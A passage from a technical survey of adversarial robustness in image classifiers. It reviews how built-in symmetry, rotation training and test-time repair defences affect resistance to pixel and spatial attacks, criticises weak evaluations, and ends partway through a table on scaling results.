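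A network's robustness therefore depends on which boundary it learns. Singla and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide two-layer convolutional network with average pooling learns the linear boundary when its training set consists of these two images. A fully connected network, in which every unit takes every pixel as input, learns a boundary whose distance from the images does not depend on their size. The finite-width networks they trained behaved almost exactly as predicted. Fooling the fully connected network took a perturbation of length close to 1, while the convolutional network took one of about 1/√d.

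### Tests of shift symmetry on real images

Singla and colleagues also attacked networks trained on real images, since two images with one dot each are far from a realistic dataset. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), fully connected networks and shift-invariant convolutional networks had similar clean accuracy, but the fully connected networks kept more of that accuracy under ten steps of PGD, especially when larger perturbations were allowed.

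Their most controlled experiment varied the amount of symmetry within one design. Each network had a single convolutional layer with 1,000 filters of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of a whole MNIST image. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the layer is fully connected. Wrap-around padding lets the filters slide, which makes the network more shift-invariant. The share of images that kept their label after a random shift rose from 18% without padding to 98% with 28 pixels of padding. The more invariant networks were less robust to PGD.

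The comparisons on larger datasets are harder to interpret because the networks also differ in depth, components and clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, residual networks kept the same prediction under random shifts more than 75% of the time, against 35% for AlexNet, an older convolutional network, and 29% for a sparse fully connected network. AlexNet and the sparse network had lower clean accuracy but lost it more slowly as the attack grew stronger. On ImageNet, AlexNet and two vision transformers were less shift-invariant than the residual networks and more robust. Singla and colleagues ruled out only one alternative explanation, batch normalisation, by including VGG networks without it, which were still less robust than AlexNet.

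Their experiments with artificial data include a case in which symmetry helps. They built classes from vectors with 2,000 entries and measured the average ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool each network.

| Data | Vectors per class | Fully connected | Shift-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors at right angles | 50 | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Random vectors at right angles | 200 | 0.060 | 0.024 |
| Sine and cosine waves | 50 | 0.129 | 0.272 |
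| Sine and cosine waves | 200 | 0.103 | 0.326 |

The shifted copies of one random vector spread through all 2,000 dimensions, so a shift-invariant network has to fit much more varied data. A shifted sine wave is still a combination of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so shifting adds no new dimensions. Singla and colleagues tentatively suggest that symmetry harms robustness when the shifted copies of different classes come close together. In another test, with fully connected networks, widening the gap between the classes improved robustness even with the number of dimensions unchanged. The effect of shift symmetry therefore depends on the data, and photographs are unlike both random vectors and pure waves.

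### Can one network resist both kinds of attack?

The near-conflict that Tramèr and Boneh proved for an artificial task, between resisting pixel noise and resisting movement, applies to any classifier, symmetric or not. Every image has a label of −1 or 1, and each of the d weak features leans towards it by only α/√d, where α is a constant. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2α/√d can therefore make all of them lean the other way. If a spatial attacker can move the one strong feature to any of N positions, a classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least

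1/2 − O(1/√N)

where the second term shrinks to zero as N grows. With enough positions, no classifier does appreciably better on average than guessing.

The conflict was much milder on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, against rotations and shifts, or against both. To train against both, they used whichever attack was more effective on each image. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 test images.

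| Training | ℓ∞ attack | Rotation and shift | Worse of the two for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ∞ attacks | 71.0% | about 9% | 8.7% |
| Against rotations and shifts | 0.0% | about 83% | 0.0% |
| Against both | – | – | 65.7% |

Protection against one attack hardly carried over to the other. But a single network trained against both had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker could choose between them. If the two defences had not conflicted at all, accuracy could have been at most 71.0%, about five points higher.

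An attacker can also combine a spatial attack with a pixel attack. Tramèr and Boneh split the budget between them, for example by using half the range of rotations and shifts and then a pixel perturbation of half the usual size. This lowered the accuracy of the network trained against both attacks from 65.7% to 56.0%. Testing the two attacks separately can therefore overstate a network's robustness.

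#### A theorem about random rotations

Kamath and colleagues prove a related trade-off for random rotations, which are more common in practice than adversarial ones. In their model, a central pixel x₀ has the same sign as the label with probability p, where p is at least one half. Many surrounding pixels each carry weak evidence, and a rotation moves them around the centre. Let a be the classifier's accuracy under a small ℓ∞ attack. Its accuracy on randomly rotated images is then at most

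(1 − a) · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.6, for example, a classifier with 50% accuracy under attack can have at most 75% on rotated images.

The bound rules out high values of both kinds of robustness only if the central pixel is unreliable, so Kamath and colleagues' conclusion that both cannot be high does not follow for every p. A classifier that uses only the central pixel ignores the weak evidence, so neither the small perturbation nor the rotation affects it. It is right with probability p in both cases, which means 95% accuracy against both if p is 0.95.

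The *Supplementary Material* to the paper gives a sharper version, whose upper and lower limits meet as p approaches one half and accuracy under attack approaches 100%. No classifier can come close to that combination, because accuracy under attack cannot exceed clean accuracy, and together with the bound this keeps accuracy under attack at or below p. The case against combining the two protections must therefore rest on experiments.

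#### Training on larger rotations

Kamath and colleagues trained standard and quarter-turn networks on randomly rotated images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, widening the range of rotations from 0° to ±180°. As the range widened, the networks became more consistent on rotated images but less robust to PGD. This happened with both types of network, and when they used shifts instead of rotations. For a standard VGG16 trained on the full range of rotations, PGD at only 2/255 changed more than half of the CIFAR-10 predictions. The average distance from test images to the decision boundary also shrank as the range widened.

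In the reverse experiment, networks trained against progressively larger ℓ∞ perturbations changed their predictions more often when the images were rotated or shifted. This happened with both PGD training and TRADES.

The table gives some of the results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10. The rotated images are turned by random angles of up to 180° in either direction, and the PGD attack has a budget of 8/255.

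| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on rotated images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.89% | 33.99% | 0.05% |
| Ordinary, with rotations | 85.00% | 83.78% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 80.08% | 33.07% | 44.88% |
| Adversarial, with rotations | 54.60% | 53.69% | 32.79% |
| Adversarial, then ordinary with rotations | 85.46% | 83.99% | 0.00% |
| CuSP | 64.96% | 61.41% | 36.01% |
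| Rotations first, then CuSP | 66.58% | 63.04% | 37.16% |

Networks without adversarial training have almost no robustness at the usual budget, so the trade-off between them shows only at smaller budgets. Adding rotations to adversarial training lowered accuracy under PGD by 12 points and clean accuracy by 25. Of the images it classified correctly before the attack, the network trained without rotations still classified 56% correctly under attack, compared with 60% for the network trained with them. Much of the lost robust accuracy therefore comes from the network's difficulty with the harder task, and a larger network might lose less. Running PGD for 100 steps instead of ten lowered the accuracy of each adversarially trained network by less than two points and did not change the comparison.

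Training in two stages did not work. Ordinary training with rotations erased the robustness from earlier adversarial training, and adversarial training without rotations erased what the network had learned about rotated images.

Kamath and colleagues' remedy, CuSP, uses curriculum learning, in which training starts with easy examples and moves to harder ones. Each step rotates an image by a random angle, runs PGD on the rotated image, and updates the network on the result. The range of angles and the pixel budget grow each time the learning rate drops, the first from 120° to 150° to 180° and the second from 2/255 to 4/255 to 8/255. Compared with adversarial training that used full-strength rotations and perturbations from the start, CuSP improved accuracy by about 10 points on clean images, 8 on rotated images and 3 under PGD.

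The gradual pixel budget probably contributes most of the gains in accuracy on clean and rotated images. Increasing only the budget, with the full range of rotations throughout, gave 62.17% accuracy on clean images, 61.07% on rotated images and only 33.63% under PGD. Increasing only the range of angles, with the budget fixed at 8/255, gave 58.08%, 55.54% and 35.57%. CuSP improves the trade-off but does not remove it. Its best version was still about 8 points behind plain adversarial training under PGD and 21 points behind ordinary training on rotated images.

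#### Local distortions behave differently

The trade-off also depends on what kind of spatial change the attacker makes. In *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, Sun, Li and Lin (2021) compared attacks that rotate or shift the whole image with flow-based attacks, which move each pixel slightly and separately. They trained networks with increasing numbers of PGD steps on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, a set of photographs of everyday objects. Training with more steps made the networks more vulnerable to rotations and shifts, as Kamath and colleagues also found, but more robust to flow-based distortions.

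To look for an explanation, Sun and colleagues mapped how strongly each pixel affects the output. Networks trained with PGD relied on a sparse set of pixels along object outlines, whereas those trained on rotations and shifts were sensitive to more of the image. A small local distortion barely changes an object's overall outline, while a rotation moves all of it. This explanation fits the results, but the maps show only a correlation.

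### A symmetric network that resists PGD without adversarial training

*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, by Longwei Wang and colleagues, provides the strongest evidence that building in symmetry helps. They built a ten-layer network in which every convolution is equivariant to quarter turns, trained it on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples, and compared it with an ordinary convolutional network trained against PGD. The table shows accuracy under PGD.

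| ℓ∞ budget | Quarter-turn network, no adversarial training | Ordinary network, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 64.96% | 67.0% |
| 0.02 | 58.87% | 60.4% |
| 0.03 | 52.37% | 54.0% |
| 0.05 | 37.80% | 42.1% |

Under FGSM with a budget of 0.03, just under 8/255, the symmetric network was slightly ahead, with 67.09% accuracy against 66.1%. If these figures reflect true robustness, changing the architecture achieves nearly as much as adversarial training. That would be very surprising, because normally trained networks usually have close to 0% accuracy under PGD at this budget.

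#### What the theorems establish

Wang and colleagues support the result with a theorem about gradients. Suppose a class score does not change when the image turns, so f(Rx) = f(x). Differentiating both sides gives

∇f(Rx) = R∇f(x)

A quarter turn only reorders the entries of the gradient, so the gradient has the same length at an image and at its three rotated copies. By the theorem, the same is true of the gradient of the difference between two class scores. An estimate of the certified radius, the score difference divided by the largest gradient length nearby, is therefore also the same for all four images.

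The gradients can be equal without being small. The theorem holds whether all four copies have a gradient of length 1 or of length 100. It compares one network's behaviour on four images and does not show whether a symmetric network has smaller gradients than an ordinary one, so it cannot explain high accuracy under attack.

Under a further theorem, the gradient varies much less along the part of a perturbation that follows the symmetry than along the part at right angles to it. This distinction makes sense for continuous rotation, where turning an image by a tiny angle changes it slightly. But the four quarter turns of an image are far apart, with no small steps between them, so every small perturbation is at right angles to the symmetry. According to the proof, symmetry does not constrain the gradient in those directions.

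#### Inconsistencies in the experiments

Wang and colleagues tested with FGSM and PGD. Accuracy fell as the perturbation budget grew, and PGD was stronger than FGSM, so the results don't show two obvious signs of gradient masking. But other defences passed similar checks and then failed against adaptive attacks, so AutoAttack would be a better test.

Results for their other networks also raise doubts. Most of these networks process the image in parallel branches, one with ordinary convolutions, one with quarter-turn convolutions and sometimes one that applies the same filters to resized copies. The ordinary branch breaks the rotation symmetry, so the theorem does not cover these networks. It does not cover scale symmetry either, because resizing changes an image's norm.

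On CIFAR-100, the network with all three branches was the most robust. Its accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.01 was 29.62%, compared with 24.72% with only the ordinary and rotation branches and 2.49% for an ordinary network. The order changed when Wang and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images corrupted with noise, blur, fog and similar effects. At 0.01, the three-branch network averaged 2.95%, the ordinary network 7.28%, and the version with only the ordinary and rotation branches 13.59%. On images where only the brightness was altered, the three-branch network scored 8.38% and the ordinary one 14.79%. If the three-branch network's symmetry produced generally smoother gradients, a change in brightness should not reverse the ranking.

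How the branches are joined matters as much as the symmetry. Concatenating their features gave the most robust networks on clean images, while a learned weighted sum of the same three branches gave almost no protection against PGD at larger budgets. Applying the different convolutions one after another did no better. So part of the differences must come from something other than symmetry, such as how the features are scaled or how well PGD works on each design.

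### Why the results disagree

The findings disagree partly because the studies used different baselines. Singla and colleagues compared convolutional networks with networks that have little or no shift symmetry. Wang and colleagues compared networks with quarter-turn symmetry to an ordinary convolutional network, which already has approximate shift symmetry. The finding that shift symmetry reduces robustness therefore does not contradict the finding that adding rotation symmetry provides some. The sine-wave example also shows that the same symmetry can help on one dataset and hurt on another.

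Kamath and colleagues' results come closer to a contradiction, because their experiments also used quarter-turn convolutions on CIFAR-10. But the main experiments kept each architecture fixed and varied the rotations in the training images, so they measured the effect of classifying more orientations rather than of replacing ordinary convolutions with symmetric ones. Random rotations also cover every angle, whereas a quarter-turn network still has to learn to recognise images rotated by 30° or 45°.

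The final layers may matter as well, because two networks with equally symmetric convolutions can learn very different boundaries. The quarter-turn network that Kamath and colleagues used on MNIST pools its features over neighbouring positions and then passes them to two fully connected layers, so it has to learn from rotated training images to make its label invariant to rotation. A network that averages over orientations has this invariance from the start. Average pooling over positions is part of the design for which Singla and colleagues proved that the dot images lead to a fragile boundary.

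The remaining differences between results could come from the attacks used. At 8/255, Kamath and colleagues' VGG16 had almost no robustness without adversarial training, with or without rotations, while Wang and colleagues reported over 50% for their symmetric network at nearly the same budget. Symmetry might explain this gap, or the attack might have failed on one of the designs. A fair comparison would give both types of network the same number of parameters, training images and rotations, train each with and without adversarial examples, and test them all with AutoAttack and a grid of rotations and shifts.

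Until then, the evidence supports using symmetric layers against the movements they cover, but not as a substitute for adversarial training. Kamath and colleagues' results do not show that every form of equivariance training lowers adversarial robustness. Their experiments varied rotations, shifts and pixel perturbations in the training data, and none used a penalty that makes inner features move with the image. Mao, Zhang and colleagues drew the broader conclusion that equivariance training lowers robustness when they chose to impose equivariance after training instead.

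## Can an attacked image be repaired at test time?

Mao and colleagues impose equivariance after training by changing the image rather than the network's weights. Before classifying an image, their program searches for a small correction that makes the network's features transform with the image again. Earlier defences applied the same idea with other constraints that clean images usually satisfy.

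Let x be the image that arrives, which an attacker may have altered. The program does not know the correct label, so it cannot lower the classification loss directly. It uses a loss L_s that needs no label, and looks for the correction r that minimises

L_s(x + r), with ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε_r

It then classifies x + r. The search works like PGD, except that the defender runs it and the loss goes down.

A first-order estimate shows when this can work. Let g_c be the input gradient of the classification loss and g_s that of L_s. A correction step of size η, taken against the sign of g_s, changes the classification loss by about

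−η · (g_c · sign(g_s))

The step helps only if the product in brackets is positive, which means the two losses tend to fall together. An attacker who knows the defence can look for a perturbation that makes the product zero or negative, and the step then does nothing or makes the error worse.

### Repair with self-supervised tasks

*Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervised Learning* (Shi, Holtz and Mishne, 2021) introduced a method called SOAP. It trains a classifier together with a self-supervised task, without adversarial examples, and then repairs each test image by changing it to reduce that task's loss. For handwritten digits, the task was to reconstruct the image. For CIFAR-10, it was either rotation prediction or label consistency, in which two altered copies of an image should get the same class scores. The best size for the correction depends on the attacker's budget,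 which the defender does not know, so SOAP tries a range of sizes for each image and keeps the smallest one that minimises the loss.

A SOAP ResNet-18 using label consistency reached 84.07% clean accuracy and 51.42% under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, compared with 74.23% and 42.11% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Without the repair, the SOAP network's accuracy under PGD was only 0.15%, so nearly all of its apparent protection came from the repair. However, the attacker had computed these perturbations against the network without the repair. Accuracy under FGSM was 51.02%, slightly lower than under PGD, which is a sign of gradient masking.

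In *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021) repaired images for adversarially trained classifiers. They trained a small extra network on clean images to turn the classifier's features into contrastive ones. At test time, their method makes several cropped and recoloured copies of the image, then searches for 40 steps for a correction of up to twice the attacker's budget that lowers the contrastive loss. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, this raised accuracy from 60.90% to 63.83% under the Carlini–Wagner attack and from 60.22% to 67.79% under AutoAttack.

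Both papers also considered an attacker who knows about the repair. This attacker maximises

L_c(x) − λ · L_s(x)

where L_c is the classification loss, so that the image fools the classifier but leaves the repair little to correct. On CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues found that a larger λ reduced the benefit of contrastive repair but weakened the attack on the classifier even more. The most harmful choice was λ = 0, which is ordinary PGD, and they concluded that the defence puts the attacker in a "lose-lose situation". This conclusion holds only for attackers who trade off the two losses on the unrepaired image. An attacker can also run the repair and attack the result.

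Lawhon, Mao and Yang (2022), in *Using Multiple Self-Supervised Tasks Improves Model Robustness*, combined contrastive learning, rotation prediction and inpainting, in which a network fills in the missing centre of an image. They expected that using several tasks would keep the correction from overfitting to any one. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 63.9% without repair, 65.3% with contrastive repair and 65.6% with all three tasks. The standard error was up to 0.4 points, so the 0.3-point difference between the two repairs could be chance. The advantage of using three tasks is more convincing on clean images, where accuracy fell from 89.7% to 87.7%, compared with 86.6% for contrastive repair alone.

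### Nine defences under stronger attacks

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked nine defences that run an iterative procedure at test time, including SOAP and contrastive repair. Seven change the image, and two change the network's internal computation. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (2/255 for closed-loop control). The last column gives the same network's accuracy without the test-time defence.

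| Defence | How it works | Inference time | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy under the new attack | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Adds a layer that solves a differential equation | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Closed-loop control | Corrects the activations of each layer | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| HD | Raises the loss summed over all classes | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
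| Anti-adversary | Raises confidence in the predicted class | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| SOAP | Lowers a self-supervised loss | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| ATLD+ | Makes the image look clean to a second network | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| AID-purifier | Makes the image look clean to a second network | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Contrastive repair | Lowers a contrastive loss | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
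| ADP | Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

(The 34.5% for closed-loop control comes from a reproduction by Croce and colleagues. The original paper claimed 50%.)

Five of the defences started with an adversarially robust network. None of them made it more robust, and four made it slightly less robust. ADP made the largest real gain, from 0% to 33.7%, but ordinary adversarial training does better and needs only one pass through the network to classify an image.

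The main tool was backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a technique from Athalye and colleagues. The attacker runs the repair as usual, computes the gradient of the classification loss at the repaired image, and uses that gradient to change the unrepaired image, as if the repair had no effect. For SOAP, Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients over all the intermediate images from the repair, to push each of them towards a wrong label. This attack, run for 1,000 iterations, reduced accuracy to 3.7%.

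Croce and colleagues also explain why contrastive repair had looked best under AutoAttack, the strongest of the original attacks. Mao and colleagues had run AutoAttack on the network without the repair, then passed the resulting images to the full defence. But AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails or when the network already misclassifies the image. The network had about 90% clean and 60% robust accuracy, so only about 30 of every 100 images were perturbed. When Croce and colleagues always passed on the most harmful perturbation they had found, accuracy with the repair was 63.9%. Attacking the full defence, with gradients averaged over 16 random draws, lowered it to 58.4%, one point below the accuracy of the network alone.

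Croce and colleagues compared each image with a batch of 50 instead of 512 so that the test would fit on one graphics card. The smaller batch may have weakened the contrastive loss. Mao and colleagues objected to this change in their later equivariance paper. They found that contrastive repair with a batch of 400 still raised an ImageNet classifier's accuracy under BPDA from 26.5% to 28.8%. They used a different dataset and their own version of the attack, so this finding does not overturn the CIFAR-10 result.

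### Restoring equivariance

An attacker tunes a perturbation to the image in its original position. If the image is flipped or resized, the perturbation may affect the features differently. In one street scene, an attacked network labelled a bicycle as pavement, and the maps it produced from transformed copies of the same image disagreed with each other. Mao and colleagues use this disagreement as the signal for the repair:

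1. The program makes eight altered copies gᵢ(x) of the image: four resized by factors between 0.3 and 2, one flipped from left to right, two rotated by up to 15°, and one with changed colours.
2. The network F computes a map of features for the original and for each copy.
3. The program undoes each spatial transformation on the feature map, giving gᵢ⁻¹(F(gᵢ(x))). It ignores any part of the image that the transformation moved out of view.
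4. It measures how well the maps agree, using cosine similarity:

   E(x) = Σᵢ cos( gᵢ⁻¹(F(gᵢ(x))), F(x) )

5. It computes the gradient of E with respect to the pixels, adds random noise, and moves each pixel value a small step in the direction of the sign.
6. It clips the result to within ε_r of the image it received.

The program repeats this 20 times, reducing the noise to zero, and then gives the corrected image to the network. The method needs no extra network because the features come from the classifier or segmentation network. For perfectly equivariant features, each cosine would be 1.

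Undoing the transformation lines up the features that come from the same part of the scene, so the program can compare them location by location. This gives many more constraints than rotation prediction does, although neighbouring features overlap, so the comparisons are far from independent.

To test whether equivariance matters, Mao and colleagues used the same transformations but averaged the features over the whole image before comparing them, which tests invariance instead. On Cityscapes street scenes, with resizing as the only transformation, the segmentation score under attack was 26.00 with equivariance and 9.90 with invariance. With rotations of 90° or more, equivariance scored 8.61. Segmentation networks do not respond equivariantly to such large rotations even on clean images, so there is no useful constraint to restore.

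### What the theorem assumes

Mao and colleagues support the use of many constraints with a theorem about information. Let Y be the correct class, X the attacked image, and S₁, …, S_k the values that the constraints would have without the attack. The theorem assumes that all classes are equally common, that the classifier does better than chance, and that each constraint adds information about the class:

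I(Y; Sᵢ | X) > 0 and I(Y; Sᵢ | X, Sⱼ) > 0

Here I is conditional mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another when the quantities after the bar are known. Under these assumptions, each added constraint raises an upper limit on accuracy.

A higher limit does not guarantee higher accuracy, and the assumptions are hard to meet. The program receives only the attacked image, X, so it has to calculate the correction and the repaired features from X, perhaps with some random noise. The results contain no information about the class beyond what is already in X, so the conditional information is zero. An attacked photograph of a cat still contains enough information for a person to recognise the cat, but the network misclassifies it. Repair may help the network classify the image correctly, but the theorem does not address that.

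The conditions are also too weak for three or more constraints, because a third constraint could add information beyond either of the other two alone but none beyond both together. Experiments give better support for using many constraints, since robustness rose when Mao and colleagues used a larger share of the available comparisons.

### Results with and without adversarial training

Mao and colleagues tested two adversarially trained networks, an ImageNet classifier and a Cityscapes segmentation network. All attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They evaluated the classifier on a random 2% of the ImageNet images and scored the segmentation network by mIoU, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions.

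| Attack | ImageNet, no repair | ImageNet, repair | Cityscapes, no repair | Cityscapes, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 49.3% | 53.23 | 48.74 |
| PGD | 26.5% | 32.2% | 26.61 | 29.65 |
| Houdini | – | – | 23.47 | 29.80 |
| Adaptive, joint objective | 26.5% | 32.2% | 26.61 | 29.63 |
| Adaptive, BPDA | 26.5% | 30.4% | 26.61 | 29.83 |

One adaptive attack raises the task loss and the equivariance score E together, so that the repair has less to correct. It was hardly more effective than PGD. BPDA, which attacks through the repair, reduced the repair's gain on ImageNet from 5.7 points to 3.9.

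Restored equivariance may not explain the ImageNet gain. The attack barely changed the equivariance score there, from 0.539 on clean images to 0.538, and the repair raised it to 0.581. On Cityscapes, the attack lowered the score from 0.694 to 0.448, so there was lost equivariance to restore. Adding random noise to the ImageNet images, without any constraint, also raised accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 28.0%.

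The repair had a much larger effect on networks without adversarial training. The next table covers Cityscapes and two collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO. Instance segmentation, which outlines each object separately, has its own precision score. Mao and colleagues did not report ImageNet results for an undefended network.

| Dataset and task | Clean, no repair | Clean, repair | PGD, no repair | PGD, repair | BPDA, repair |
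|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, segmentation | 58.29 | 37.95 | 1.31 | 30.76 | 11.64 |
| PASCAL VOC, segmentation | 69.52 | 56.58 | 6.46 | 43.51 | 25.68 |
| MS-COCO, segmentation | 63.02 | 44.71 | 2.62 | 24.51 | 18.69 |
| MS-COCO, instance segmentation | 34.5 | 23.4 | 0.0 | 21.3 | 9.9 |

The joint objective lowered the repaired Cityscapes score only to 30.28, but BPDA lowered it to 11.64. The claim that the attacker loses either way therefore does not hold for undefended networks. The repair still beat the contrastive, rotation and invariance versions under BPDA on all four tasks. But on Cityscapes, adversarial training without repair scored higher, at 26.61 under PGD and 23.47 under Houdini.

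#### Clean accuracy and cost

The repair also lowers performance on clean images, by up to 20 points in these tests. A smaller limit on the correction reduces this drop. For the adversarially trained Cityscapes network, a limit of 4/255 raised the score under BPDA from 26.61 to 28.53 and lowered the clean score by less than one point.

Another option is to repair only images with a low equivariance score. This raised the clean score of the undefended Cityscapes network from 37.95 to 51.13. But an attacker can avoid triggering the repair by aiming for a high equivariance score, which the joint objective rewards. The test would also help little with the ImageNet classifier, whose equivariance scores were almost the same on clean and attacked images.

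For MS-COCO segmentation, the full repair increased the time per image from 0.016 to 1.653 seconds, about a hundredfold, and memory use from 0.4 to 10.4 gigabytes. A separate timing in the same paper gives a slowdown of about 37 times.

### How far the equivariance defence has been tested

Croce and colleagues published their evaluation ten months before the equivariance defence appeared, and no independent test of similar strength seems to have followed. The ImageNet result is better supported than the original results for SOAP and contrastive repair, because some of the gain remained under an attack through the repair. But the attacks were weaker than those Croce and colleagues used.

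On the undefended networks, BPDA ran for only ten steps. The repair also uses random noise, which raised the score under PGD on MS-COCO from 16.68 to 24.51. Croce and colleagues recommend averaging gradients over such randomness or fixing the random seed. Mao and colleagues do not report doing either, or running any black-box attacks.

A stronger attack could reduce the gain reported on Cityscapes. The adversarially trained network with repair scored slightly higher under BPDA (29.83) than under PGD (29.65), even though BPDA takes the repair into account and PGD does not. Houdini was the most harmful attack on the same network without repair, but there is no result for BPDA with Houdini's objective.

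BPDA assumes that the repair's derivative is close to the identity matrix I, which may also be false here. If r(x) is the correction, the repaired image is x + r(x), and its derivative is I + ∂r/∂x. BPDA ignores the second term. Suppose the repair cancels 80% of any change in one direction and none in another. The attacker's changes are then five times as effective in the second direction, but BPDA treats the two directions as equal and wastes part of the perturbation budget on the first. Averaging gradients over the intermediate images, as in the attack on SOAP, would be a useful next test.

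### Evaluations since 2025

More recent defences often repair images with diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. The defence adds noise to the attacked image, which partly masks the perturbation, and the model then removes the noise. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), an early version called DiffPure was reported to reach 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but a later evaluation found that such gains had been overestimated. Early tests used approximate gradients because computing exact ones through all the denoising steps needs a lot of memory.

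*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that BPDA works reasonably well against blurring and JPEG compression, which barely change a clean image, but much less well against diffusion models, which change it more. It also found that purification rarely restores the original image and instead tends to smooth the network's response to small perturbations. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) makes exact gradients practical to compute and describes purification defences as particularly susceptible to attacks that use these gradients.

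Like the equivariance defence, *TARO* (2026) optimises the image directly, but its objective comes from a diffusion model. It was more robust to adaptive ℓ∞ attacks than earlier diffusion and test-time optimisation methods, and its clean accuracy remained high.

Other work protects CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text descriptions. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) introduced test-time counterattacks (TTC), which make a small change to the image that moves its features as far as possible from where they started. The idea is that an attacked image sits in an unusual region of the feature space and needs a push to leave it. *ATAC* (2025) proposed a different correction and tested both methods on six datasets, using attacks adapted to each. One attack on *ATAC* deliberately triggers the correction while maximising the loss of the whole system.

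One result in *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), a comparison of eight test-time defences for CLIP, shows why high scores still need checking. The anti-adversary method reaches 78.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.1% for CLIP alone. But the method only raises the network's confidence in the label it already predicts. Croce and colleagues pointed out that this leaves wrong labels wrong, apart from rare numerical effects that disappear with smaller steps. Unless the version tested on CLIP took steps large enough to change many labels, most of the gain must come from the attack failing to find adversarial examples that still exist.

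## How much do these methods add to larger models and more data?

Researchers have tested most auxiliary tasks and penalties on fairly small networks trained only on the original dataset. The most robust classifiers score well mainly because they use larger networks, longer training and, on CIFAR-10, tens or hundreds of millions of computer-generated images. A method that adds five points of robust accuracy to a ResNet-18 may add much less to one of these classifiers.

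### The most robust classifiers in late 2026

RobustBench ranks a WideResNet-94-16, a residual network with 94 layers, each 16 times the standard width, first on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained it with 300 million synthetic images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. A vision transformer that is not on the leaderboard has since scored higher. Wu, Song and colleagues also trained it with synthetic images, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*.

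On ImageNet, the top leaderboard model in *VanillaBench* is a large Swin Transformer (Swin-L) with an added component called MeanSparse. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) went well beyond it with about a billion parameters and a billion training images. All figures below are for ℓ∞ attacks.

| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
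| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Billion-parameter model | – | 71.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The last figure is probably too high. MeanSparse changes the activations of a trained network to suppress small variations in its features. On CIFAR-10, it appeared to raise the WideResNet-94-16's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack using BPDA lowered that to 73.10%, below the original network's accuracy. The same happened with a second CIFAR-10 network and on CIFAR-100. *VanillaBench* uses the uncorrected 75.28% for CIFAR-10, so its ImageNet figure may need a similar correction.

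Robust models are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary classifiers. *VanillaBench* compared the ten most robust models on each leaderboard with the best ordinary classifier and found average gaps of 5.9 points on CIFAR-10, 13.1 on ImageNet and 21.2 on CIFAR-100.

### What each ingredient contributes

The two leading CIFAR-10 recipes both use TRADES with a ten-step attack, average the weights during training, and apply label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others. Both also mix real photographs with images from a diffusion model. The diffusion model is trained on CIFAR-10's training images, so RobustBench does not count its output as extra data.

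Data made the largest difference. The table shows leaderboard results for one architecture, WideResNet-70-16, from papers published between 2020 and 2023.

| Added training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Real photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million synthetic | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million synthetic, from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |

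The 8.7-point gain from real photographs is the cleanest comparison, because the first two results come from the same paper, while the later papers also changed other settings. Still, 50 million good images did better than 100 million from an older generator, which suggests that image quality matters as much as the number of images.

Wu and colleagues varied the training data but kept the training method the same. Their smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, had 56.9% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD when trained only on real images, and 73.8% when 90% of the images were synthetic. Part of that 17-point difference is probably due to robust overfitting in the network trained only on real images, because they did not stop training early.

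The other ingredients mattered less, apart from large changes in network size:

| Change | Effect on robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
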